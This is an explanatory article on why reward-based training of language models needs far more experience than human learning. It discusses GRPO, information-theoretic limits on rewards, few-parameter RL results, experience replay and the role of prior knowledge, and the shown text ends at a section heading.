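# Sample efficiency of reward-based learning compared with human learning from rich feedback

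## Rewards, richer feedback and what sample efficiency means

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* describes the field as a formal version of that idea. People learn by trial and error too, but they also get explanations and corrections, and they often notice they are going wrong before anyone scores them. Machines that learn from rewards usually need far more practice than people to reach the same skill, and researchers disagree about why.

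### Learning from reward

Suppose a robot has twenty moves to find its way out of a building. It starts in a room with two doors, one of which leads to a second room with two doors. One of those leads to a third room, where one door leads outside. Every wrong door leads to a wing with no exit, where the robot wanders until its moves run out. It can also waste a move by spinning on the spot.

An attempt (also called an episode or rollout) is one complete try, from the first room to the exit or the twentieth move. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. Here, the policy gives a probability for each door and for the spin in each room. The reward is 1 for getting outside and 0 otherwise. In the general form that Barto gives in *Reinforcement Learning*, the learner receives some representation of the current state at each time step and picks one of the available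 actions. One step later, it gets a reward, which is a single real number, and finds itself in a new state.

A robot that picks doors at random gets out in about one attempt in eight. Policy gradient methods, which are used for most of the reinforcement learning on today's language models, make the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely and those in poorly rewarded attempts less likely. In the simplest version, the reward multiplies the size of the change, so the seven failures change nothing and the one success strengthens every move in it, including a spin in the second room if the robot made one. Practical versions subtract an average reward first, so that failures count against the moves made in them. Working out which moves earned the reward is called credit assignment. Policy gradients handle it mostly by averaging over many attempts, which works because every success includes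 the correct doors but only some include spins.

A value function, which is a learned estimate of how much reward is still to come from the present situation, can speed this up. For the random robot, the true values are about 1/8 in the first room, 1/4 in the second, 1/2 in the third and 0 in any dead-end wing. With good estimates, the learner can recognize a wrong first door immediately by the drop from 1/8 to 0, before the attempt ends. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used chess to explain the idea to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). A player who loses a piece can tell that the last few moves were bad without finishing the game. However, the learner also needs experience to acquire the value function.

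Some learners also build a world model, which predicts the result of each action, and use it to plan. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), such model-based methods need fewer samples than model-free ones because a model-free learner must visit many states before its value estimates come close to the true values.

Developers apply reinforcement learning to language models late in training. They start with pretraining, in which a network of initially random numbers learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. The text supplies the correct next token, so nobody has to grade the predictions. Developers then usually train the model to imitate examples of the answers they want, and they apply rewards after that. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict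 their choices, and its score serves as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and returns the reward, which suits mathematics and coding. The model is the policy, each token is an action, and an attempt is a whole solution, which can be thousands of tokens long.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord dates the shift to RL to 2024. Until then, developers had mainly scaled up pretraining. It matters that pretraining comes first. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, once worked there on agents that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages but weren't built on a language model. He told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that such agents press keys haphazardly and get rewards too rarely to learn. A pretrained model succeeds often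 enough for rewards to strengthen the behavior that worked.

### Three distinctions that often get merged

Course notes from the Gureckis Lab compare reward to a grade in a class. The grade is higher when the student does well, but the student cannot work out from the grade alone how to answer any particular question. Complaints about learning from reward often start from cases like this, which combine three properties that can occur separately.

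Feedback is sparse if it comes rarely, often once at the end of an attempt, and dense if it comes at many points along the way. Quite separately, it may be a scalar, a single number that scores the behaviour, or it may be rich, with some indication of what went wrong or how to improve. And it may come from outside or from the learner's own judgement (self-generated evaluation). Familiar cases fall all over this grid:

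| Feedback | How often | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running score in an arcade game | dense | scalar | external |
| Unit test that returns only pass or fail | sparse | scalar | external |
| Error log from the same unit test | sparse | rich | external |
| Teacher's comment on a finished essay | sparse | rich | external |
| Chess player's sense of having lost ground | dense | scalar | self-generated |
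| Musician hearing a wrong note | dense | rich | self-generated |

Several of these placings depend on design choices. Earlier work on video games gave the learner a continuously updated score, but *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) gave a reward only at the end, to mimic how most people play. A unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result, produces a lot of text when the code crashes. Standard RLVR discards that text and keeps only the pass-or-fail result, whereas the training method in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) also uses the execution logs.

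The musician is a harder case because the sound comes from outside, but nobody marks the note as wrong, and the musician judges it with an ear that took years to train. The feedback counts as rich here because a musician usually hears whether the note was sharp or flat. Some feedback contains no evaluation at all. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), agents learn from the states their actions lead to, without any external reward.

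These distinctions matter because most proposed remedies change only one or two of these properties. A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, makes feedback dense, but each score is still a single number. A value function also gives dense feedback as single numbers, but the learner generates them itself. An error log is rich but may arrive only once. If frequent written comments beat a final score in an experiment, the feedback was both more frequent and richer, so the result alone cannot show which change helped.

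### What to count

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. *Repetition as Reinforcement* (2026) measures experience by counting interactions with the environment, as is usual in games and robotics. There are many other measures, and the choice can change which learner is more sample-efficient. Suppose two language models learn to repair faulty programs until both fix 80% of a test set (the numbers in this example are invented). Model A submits a repair and gets a pass or a fail. Model B runs the program repeatedly as it works, and a programmer writes a comment after each attempt. Model B also practised on 5,000 similar exercises beforehand.

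| What one counts | Model A | Model B | Needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 50 | B |
| Environment steps (runs of the program) | 1,000 | 1,500 | A |
| Tokens written | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | A |
| Human comments | 0 | 50 | A |
| Attempts, with earlier practice | 1,000 | 5,050 | A |

"Model B is twenty times more sample-efficient" is true on the first row and false on all the others.

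The same experience can be counted in several ways. Atari 100k, a benchmark of old video games, allows a learner 100,000 environment steps, which is 400,000 frames (each action lasts four frames) or about two hours of play. Where people supply the feedback, their labels are often the scarce resource. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) matched the results of training on 200,000 human choices with fewer than 20,000, and they extrapolate a thousandfold reduction at a million labels. Some labels take more time and effort to give than others. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which deals with robots that work alongside people, therefore also treats time per query and mental effort as measures. A yes-or-no rating is quick to give, for example, but the robot needs more of them.

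Imagined practice also makes it harder to decide which samples to count. In a comment on Samuel Knoche's essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from 40 million games against itself. Suppose it had needed only 100 games with an external simulator, to learn the rules, and could have played the rest "in its head". Byrnes would still count the 40 million when comparing the program with a person, because someone replaying a game mentally is taking in little else at the time. An engineer with plenty of computing power and little real data would reasonably count the 100.

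Sample efficiency also depends on what the learner already knew. Knoche argues that it is poorly defined until one specifies this prior knowledge, because the same network can learn very slowly from random weights and quickly from a good starting point. A frontier language model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example. On a small set of related problems, *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Transfer and Architectural Priors* (2018) reports a 50-fold gain from starting with a suitable representation. The paper also describes people as very good at seeing a new problem as one they have already solved. Leaving earlier learning out of the count is fine for predicting how fast somebody will pick up the next task, but it is a mistake when the number is used to judge the learning algorithm.

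### Four explanations of the gap

Karpathy blames the training signal, and told Patel in October 2025 that reinforcement learning amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". In his example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three of them reach the answer at the back of the book. Training then makes every token in those three more likely, including the steps that led nowhere. He said a person would never make hundreds of attempts, and after finding a solution would go back over it and judge which parts went well. He saw no equivalent in the language models of the time, though he had noticed papers attempting one. If he is right, richer feedback should narrow the gap even when the model and its prior knowledge stay the same. His further claim, that people hardly use reinforcement learning outside motor skills, is shakier, and he offers no experiment to support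 it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He says he predicts people, including himself, better when he assumes they do use it for thinking, but he offers no experiment either.

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that a large part of the human advantage is an internal value function, a running judgement of how well one is doing. When reinforcement learning is "done naively", he said, the model learns nothing until it gets a score for its finished solution. A teenager learning to drive can sense from the start how badly it is going, and is ready after about ten hours without any outside score. Sutskever suspects that emotions are part of this value function. Patel objected that half-finished solutions may be too varied for a model to learn their value, a difficulty he recalled from the DeepSeek R1 paper, but Sutskever expected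 deep learning to be able to do it. He conceded that a value function achieves nothing that training could not achieve without it, "just more slowly", and he thinks the deeper trouble is that models generalize much worse than people. The first concession does little to weaken his explanation, because slower learning is what poor sample efficiency means. The point about generalization is more serious, because a good value function would not fix that problem.

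On the prior-knowledge view, most of the gap comes from comparing learners with different prior experience. Knoche writes that people who learn to drive in 30 hours are fine-tuning after about two decades of pretraining. Byrnes accepts that the raw comparison is unfair, but replies that no known general algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on games, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours, so something is missing even with experience held equal. Patel raises a related objection in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), where he says that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while an already pretrained model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. If prior knowledge explains nearly all of the gap, the number of attempts a model needs should fall steeply as pretraining improves.

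Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, defend learning from a single scalar reward, provided that the learner has a good world model and a good reward function. They sketch a network that computes this reward from the learner's interactions with the user and the environment. For the goal "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction would adjust the mix over time. Their leading example is AlphaProof, which saw around a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. AlphaProof shows that a system can achieve a lot by learning from reward, but it does little to show that the system can do so with little experience. Neuroscience offers better support on that point, though it is still speculative. Adam Marblestone, formerly of Google DeepMind's neuroscience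 team, told Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025) of a "personal hunch" that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, which switch on at different stages of development. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a similar picture, due to Byrnes, in which a mostly hardwired part of the brain supplies rewards to a part that learns.

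*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) comes closest to a direct test. In it, an agent with built-in notions of objects, physics and goals played 90 simple video games. The agent learned faster than people on roughly two-thirds of them and was almost always within a factor of ten of human performance. Its designers wrote those notions in by hand, so the result supports the prior-knowledge view at least as well as it supports Silver and Sutton's.

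The disagreement with Karpathy is also partly about definitions. Silver and Sutton count any trial-and-error learning towards a goal as reinforcement learning, even when a model's weights stay fixed and it only adapts to feedback within its context. Their definition would include a person who reviews a solution and tries again. Karpathy means the narrower practice of making whole attempts more or less likely based on their final score. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to about whether that practice wastes experience.

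## How much a single reward can teach

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard policy gradient method for RLVR. Its predecessor, PPO, used a value function to estimate whether an attempt went better or worse than expected. GRPO drops the value function and instead compares each attempt's reward with the average across several attempts at the same question.

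### One update, step by step

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a math problem, each 10,000 tokens long, and two of them reach the right answer. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus that average, or +0.75 for a correct attempt and -0.25 for a wrong one.

For each of the 80,000 tokens, the update then computes the change in the model's weights that would make that token more likely at that point in the text, and multiplies that change by the advantage of the whole attempt. The multiplier is +0.75 for every token of a correct attempt and -0.25 for every token of a wrong one, so the key idea in a correct solution gets the same multiplier as an unnecessary step or a comma.

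Useful steps stand out only because the pushes on other steps tend to cancel. If all eight attempts begin by restating the problem, the two correct ones and six wrong ones give that step a net push of 2 × 0.75 - 6 × 0.25 = 0. A substitution that appears in both correct attempts and one wrong one gets a net push of about 1.25. But a pointless detour that appears in one correct attempt and no others gets +0.75, which takes more attempts to undo.

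Practical versions add two refinements, and *AgentMath* (2025) gives the full formula. The first divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.43 here, so the advantages become about +1.73 and -0.58. The second limits how far one batch can move the model. Trainers often update the model several times on the same attempts, so GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. Once the ratio of current to original probability leaves a narrow band around 1, GRPO stops pushing that token's probability further in the same direction.

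Dividing by the standard deviation also changes which questions count most. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight as 1/√(p(1 - p)), where p is the pass rate. A question that the model gets right 1 time in 100 counts about five times as much as one it gets right half the time. With MaxRL, a newer method that uses 1/p, it counts fifty times as much.

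No weighting helps if all eight attempts fail, because the average reward and every advantage are then 0. The model learns nothing from the 80,000 tokens it wrote. It also learns nothing if all eight succeed, because every attempt then matches the average. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, adds that such groups weaken the update and make it noisier. At a pass rate of 1 in 100, about 92% of groups contain no success. At 1 in 100,000, only one group in 12,500 contains any, so the model writes about a billion tokens for each success.

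Low pass rates also make the successful groups less reliable. At a pass rate of 1 in 2, 100 attempts should produce 50 successes, give or take 5. At 1 in 100, they should produce 1, give or take 1. At the lower rate, training alternates between long stretches with no signal and sudden jumps based on one or two lucky attempts.

### Counting bits

Information theory puts an upper limit on what a reward can teach. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model gives the right answer with probability p, showing it that answer provides -log₂ p bits, so a less expected answer provides more information. Telling the model only whether its own answer was right provides, on average, at most -p log₂ p - (1 - p) log₂(1 - p) bits, which is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p.

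| Pass rate | Showing the answer | Pass-or-fail result, at most | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.8% |

The first row roughly corresponds to an untrained model completing "The sky is" by picking at random from 100,000 tokens. If it picks "serendipity", the reward rules out only that token and leaves 99,999 candidates, whereas ordinary text would supply the correct token, "blue".

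A learner that sees the right answer can always work out whether its own was right, so on average the answer gives it at least as much information as the reward. The formulas seem to show the opposite at pass rates above 1 in 2. At 9 in 10, for example, they give 0.47 bits for the reward and 0.15 for the answer. This happens because they compare an average over two outcomes with the surprise of one particular answer.

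Patel, who made this comparison, argues that the table still makes reinforcement learning look better than it is. By the power laws for how models improve with scale, raising a pass rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computing as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Pass rates therefore belong on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, there are five equal steps from 1 in 100,000 to certainty, and during the first three an attempt yields less than a tenth of a bit.

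This is a strong argument against teaching a model language by reward alone, which nobody proposes. It applies much less to a pretrained model that already solves a third of its training problems. Patel similarly concludes that pretraining raises the pass rate enough to make rewards informative, which would explain why RLVR seems mostly to bring out abilities the model already had.

Patel compares the information gained per attempt, while Ord's article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers how many tokens each attempt uses. Ord estimates that a token of pretraining text carries at most 16 bits, and about 3 bits once training is well under way and the model can guess most of what comes next. DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. At that length, RLVR gives under 1 bit per 10,000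 tokens. For tasks that would take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that each attempt uses a million tokens, which gives under 1 bit per million tokens. Overall, he estimates that RLVR provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

His figure of 3 bits per token is uncertain. As a check, he divides GPT-4's capacity by the number of tokens it trained on and gets about 3 bits per token, but this assumes that each of the model's weights holds about 30 bits. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, cites evidence that networks store about 2 bits per weight, which would lower the result to 0.2 bits per token. The same article puts the remaining surprise in typical text at around 1 bit per token. Even so, a correction of this size makes little difference to a ratio of many thousands.

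Ord's own caveats matter more. His figures are upper limits, and a learner may gain far less than either. A reward for partial success could carry more than 1 bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly matters at all.

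Thinking Machines also sketches a proof that the ceiling holds for policy gradients. The update from one attempt is the advantage multiplied by a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction in which the attempt's text becomes more likely. The model could compute this direction before anyone had checked the answer, so it contains no information about what the checker rewards. All of that information comes through the advantage, which is a single number. If the advantage can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, however large the model is.

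### Large gains from few bits

The AI researcher Beren Millidge at first accepted Ord's reasoning, but found it hard to reconcile with results in practice. Reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or thousand steps. Even ten steps can produce strong gains, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing.

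Part of the puzzle comes from counting steps, each of which contains many attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples first, made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in every step, so ten steps contain 5,120 attempts. If each attempt provides at most one bit, ten steps provide at most 5,120 bits, about as much as a hundred words of plain text take up on a disk. That would mean so little information can noticeably improve a model with billions of weights.

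One way to test this is to limit how much a model can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter for each large matrix in the network. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices, and the rank sets how thin they are. In Thinking Machines' supervised experiments, where models learned to imitate example answers, small adapters fell behind full training once the dataset outgrew their capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, did as well as full training.

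The bit count predicts this. The run on MATH, a set of competition problems, used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so it could deliver at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama model has 3 million trainable numbers, which is more than enough to store them. The test isn't very demanding, though, because the adapter could have held several times as many bits.

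In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family by adjusting only 13 numbers, or 208 bits. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised the score to 55.2%, so adjusting 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the gain from full training. Adjusting 196 numbers gave 87% of it.

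On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model reached about 91% when reinforcement learning adjusted only 13 numbers. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper's text gives a starting score of 76%, while its results table lists 76.0% for a smaller model and 88.2% for this one. A more useful comparison is with imitation, where the same model learned from worked solutions by adjusting the same 13 numbers and reached only 83%. Imitation generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

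A method for solving word problems cannot fit in 208 bits, so the model must already have had the method, and the update made the model use it. Morris and colleagues suggest that the update may mostly change style, such as by making the model write longer solutions. This account also fits the findings that larger models needed fewer adjustable numbers and that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, so its results probably overstate what such a small update could do for another model. All the tests were in mathematics.

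Results with very little data support the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that, in some settings, a model can improve its reasoning by practising on one problem. This is consistent with the ceiling, because the model attempts the problem many times and each attempt brings its own result. A thousand attempts at a pass rate near 1 in 2 can provide close to a thousand bits. More surprisingly, the gains carry over to other problems. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on a single, carefully chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. One mathematics problem contains no chemistry, so the model must have learned its chemistry earlier.

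### Few bits, well aimed

In July 2026, Millidge proposed an explanation for the fast gains that accepts the same bit count. A reward supplies perhaps one bit, but that bit is about success at the task itself, while most of the far larger amount of information from pretraining is about the wrong objective. In pretraining, the model has to learn to predict every token, including turns of phrase that don't affect whether a solution works, and the corrections it receives on those are noise for the purposes of the task.

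Morris and colleagues had proposed much the same hypothesis in February. A worked solution doesn't show which of its features made it succeed, so a learner that imitates it has to store everything, including incidental wording. With rewards, only the features that help correlate with high scores. Over many attempts, the useful signal adds up while the random variation cancels. This would explain why imitation did so badly when training adjusted only 13 parameters.

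Millidge accepts that each reward carries few bits, which limits what reinforcement learning can do. It works when the desired behaviour is a small change from what the model already does, and it could not teach a language from scratch. He thinks this is why developers now put so much effort into "mid-training", a stage of ordinary next-token training on text that resembles the target task. Mid-training raises the pass rate and leaves less to learn from rewards. By contrast, older programs that learned Atari games from random weights needed enormous amounts of play because they had to learn everything from rewards, including how to see, which a person who picks up the same game in minutes already knows.

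This is close to the prior-knowledge view. If Millidge is right, whether a learner looks efficient depends mainly on how much it still has to learn when the rewards begin.

Millidge's evidence that aim is what matters is weaker. He says that training a model repeatedly on its own successful attempts, with a target for every token, works less well than policy gradients because the useful signal is lost in the noise of predicting all the other tokens. But in November 2026 Sheng and colleagues showed that imitation can recover nearly everything.

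Researchers saved all the attempts from a 1,000-step reinforcement learning run on a small Qwen model. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only to predict the saved text, with one update per batch, in the original order. This student model received no rewards, and nothing marked which answers were right. Throughout training, its scores on four benchmarks differed from the original run's by an average of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. When the researchers reversed the batch order, the student's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates. It then fell back to 57% as the student reached the attempts from early in the run, because the student became as good as whichever version of the model had written the text.

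Repeated training on the last batch alone almost matched the results of full training. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, it cut the gap to the fully trained model from 71.9 percentage points to 0.9. In the mathematics run, a batch was 4,096 attempts, or 0.1% of the total. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches to come within one percentage point.

So imitating every token isn't too noisy to pass on the skill, at least when the whole network can change. Both results can be true because Millidge's model imitates its current self, while the student in this experiment imitates a version that rewards have already improved. The rewards were still needed to find the better behaviour. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into this search, and comparatively little into learning from the results.

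The mathematics run used about four million scored attempts to discover something that the same model, with the same prior knowledge, could then learn from a few thousand good, unscored examples, about a thousandth as many. This supports Karpathy's complaint about the signal, but someone or something has to produce the good examples first.

### Getting more out of each reward

The simplest way to get more from pass-or-fail results is to choose better questions. A question with a pass rate of 1 in 2 yields up to twelve times as much information per attempt as one with a pass rate of 1 in 100. *DAPO* samples questions until the batch is full, discarding those where all attempts succeed or all fail, and reaches the same performance sooner. *Prompt replay* (2026) saves questions with pass rates near 1 in 2 and retries them later.

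Both methods tend to neglect the hardest questions, which are often the ones developers most want a model to learn. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this objection to *DAPO* and gives hard questions more attempts. At a pass rate of 1 in 100, eight attempts have an 8% chance of including a success, while 100 attempts have a 63% chance. The extra attempts take more computation, but they help with questions the model can occasionally solve. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, all 100 attempts will still almost certainly fail.

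Where people supply the feedback, a learner can also choose what to ask them. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2023) worked on the theory of which information an agent should seek and retain. Several of the same researchers took part in Asghari and colleagues' experiment, which matched its baseline with less than a tenth of the choices between answers. Their model writes sixteen answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks, which make slightly different predictions, estimate which answer in each pair a person would prefer, and the method asks about the pair on which they disagree most. If the prompt asks for the sentiment of a comment, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is informative, while a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." adds almost nothing.

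Choosing questions well accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The baseline collected all of its choices on answers from the original model, while the new method updates the model as choices come in, which helps considerably even without the hundred networks. The choices also came from a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which simulated people. It turned scores into choices with the same formula that the learner used to interpret them, and real people are unlikely to fit that formula so well. The projected thousandfold saving rests on extending two fitted curves far beyond the data. The tenfold saving was measured, but it is a saving in choices, and the method uses extra computing to write sixteen answers for each one.

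Another approach is to reuse old attempts, which is called experience replay in reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), language-model training mostly doesn't do this. Methods like GRPO take a few update steps on each batch of attempts and then discard them. One reason is that the model changes quickly, so old attempts soon differ from what it would write now. When Sheng and colleagues replayed a run's original updates, rewards included, on its saved attempts, the model's score on MATH-500 fell almost to zero by step 100. They attribute this to subtracting the average reward, which does no harm on fresh attempts. Once the model has drifted slightly from the version that wrote the attempts, however, the subtraction pushes it further away.

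Replay buffers can beat plain GRPO on language models, although Millidge wrote that they do worse. The method in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) discards attempts past a certain age, always mixes in fresh ones, and prefers old attempts with large advantages, which are the rare successes and the rare failures. It beat GRPO with three sizes of Qwen model across five mathematics benchmarks. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) replaces groups in which every attempt got the same reward with recent groups that had mixed results.

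*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* treats reusing old attempts as a trade-off between stale data and the computing needed to generate new attempts, which can take more than 80% of the computing in a training run. With a well-chosen buffer, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model reached the same accuracy on MATH with up to 40% less computing. It learned slightly less per update, but each update took less computing. The saving is useful but small beside Ord's factors. Reusing an attempt brings no new information from the checker, so replay can only recover what the first update failed to use.

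An attempt contains much more information than its reward, however. The *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* survey describes an older technique, hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt with the goal it did achieve. A robot that pushed a block to the wrong place has still learned how to push a block to that place. Thinking Machines points out that the limit of about one bit per attempt may apply only to policy gradients, since a learner that also predicts what it will observe could take in far more. Patel gives the example of a founder who learns a great deal from the years she spends on a failed first company, with very little of it coming from the single fact that the company failed.

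## How large the gap with human learners is, and what prior knowledge explains

In 2015, DeepMind's DQN program learned dozens of Atari games from the screen. It played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the professional games tester it competed with had practised for about two hours on each. DQN therefore had roughly 460 times as much practice, which is a small gap for comparisons of this kind.

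| Skill | A person's experience | A machine's experience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Atari game, DQN | 2 hours | 38 days | 460 |
| An Atari game, EfficientZero V2 | 2 hours | 2 hours, plus imagined play | 1, or far more |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar | under a year | 13,300 years, plus 18 years of human games | over 13,000 |
| Language | 200 million words by adulthood | 15 to 40 trillion tokens | 75,000 to 200,000 |
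| Driving, practice only | 20 hours | 330 million hours | 17 million |
| Driving, counting the first 16 years of life | 93,000 waking hours | 330 million hours | 3,600 |

The human figures for words and driving practice come from Patel, and Knoche collected or estimated most of the machine figures below DQN's. The driving rows use the ten billion miles Tesla's customers have driven with its software, at an assumed 30 miles per hour.

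Those two rows differ by a factor of almost 5,000 only because one counts the teenager's earlier life. Both probably overstate the machine's training data, since not every mile driven is used for training. Using Waymo's 200 million driverless miles instead of Tesla's ten billion lowers the lifetime ratio to about 70, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

The language row has a different problem because the model and the human reach different levels of skill at different things. According to Knoche, language models already predicted the next token better than people by 2022. A frontier model also learns a good deal of law, medicine and programming that few 18-year-olds know. A fairer comparison would use the amount of text a model needs to learn what an 18-year-old knows, but neither Knoche nor Patel gives a figure for that.

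### Practice in imagination

EfficientZero V2 (Wang et al., 2024) starts from random weights and learns each game from about two hours of play. Its median score over 26 games is 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1. Knoche counts 15 games on which it beats the human score, mostly fast games with frequent points. It scored 62,000 on Asterix, where the human scored 8,500. On Private Eye, where points are rare and depend on moves made long before, it scored 100 and the human scored about 70,000.

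It gets so much out of two hours by learning a world model. The robot looking for its way out of the building can find out where all six doors lead in four attempts, if one goes wrong in each of the three rooms and one gets out. A policy gradient learner would need many more attempts. If the robot draws a map, it can run thousands of attempts on the map and improve its policy after each one, without taking another real step.

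In a video game, the agent has to learn how the game responds to its actions. It stores what it saw, what it did and what happened next, and trains a network to predict the next situation and the reward. Then it starts from a stored situation, picks an action, uses the network to predict the result, and repeats this for several steps. Dreamer, a series of agents from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains its policy on these simulated attempts. EfficientZero V2 also runs simulations before each real move. It samples a few candidate actions and runs most of its simulations on the promising ones. Later it uses its improved model to compute better training targets from old experience.

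Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game itself. It learned a simulator of the game from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, together with their mouse and keyboard actions, and practised only inside that simulator. Collecting diamonds takes thousands of actions in a row, and earlier agents that learned from 100 times as much data did substantially worse. The simulator could still predict most effects of an action when only 100 of the hours included mouse and keyboard records. The experience Dreamer 4 needed can be correctly counted either as zero attempts in the real game or as 2,500 hours of human play, which is more than a year of full-time work.

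Byrnes would count imagined attempts in any comparison with people, as he does for AlphaZero. One commenter on Knoche's essay suggested that people, like EfficientZero V2, might also learn from simulated attempts, running them unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes finds this implausible. Nobody has counted a person's imagined attempts, so for now the claim that EfficientZero V2 learns as fast as a person holds only for playing time.

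### What people bring to a new game

The comparison also puts EfficientZero V2 at a disadvantage, because the human players already knew about ladders, keys and falling. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps by having people play a game altered so that the knowledge no longer applied.

Knoche describes how the researchers altered a simple platform game to hide one kind of cue at a time. One version replaced the recognizable objects with uniform blocks, so players could no longer tell a key from a monster by looking. Another added many distracting blocks that made it hard to see what mattered. A third used background textures to hide which surfaces and ladders players could use. In another, things that worked the same way looked different, so learning about one ladder helped little with the next. The researchers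 also rotated the game by 90 degrees, so that gravity pulled sideways.

Individual changes slowed players down substantially. When the researchers hid the main object cues all at once, players took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorizing moves.

Changing how a game looks might make it harder for any learner, so the researchers also tested a reinforcement learning agent without human knowledge on a smaller, related game. The agent gets rewards for curiosity. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made little difference to it. Only the version in which similar things looked different slowed it down. This suggests that the changes mostly stopped people from using what they already knew and left the underlying problem about as hard as before.

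A factor of about ten is still small compared with DQN's 460. But people in the hardest version kept their eyesight, their control of the keys, their sense of space, and their expectation that objects persist and that causes have effects. The experiment could not remove these, so tenfold is closer to a lower limit on how much prior knowledge helps.

Tsividis and colleagues did the reverse in 2021. They gave their agent human-like assumptions, and it roughly kept pace with people on 90 simple games. Commenters on Knoche's essay disagreed about what this shows. One objected that the agent does not use deep learning, so it cannot explain the gap between deep learning and people. Another replied that if known algorithms match people once they have good priors, the human advantage must lie largely in the priors, and that people's poor results without their usual cues support the same conclusion.

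The reply is persuasive about priors but overstates its case about algorithms. The agent also learned in an unusual way, by forming explicit theories of each game's rules and planning with them. Because its designers changed the prior knowledge and the learning method together, the result cannot show how much each contributed.

### Senses, genes and the cost of the next skill

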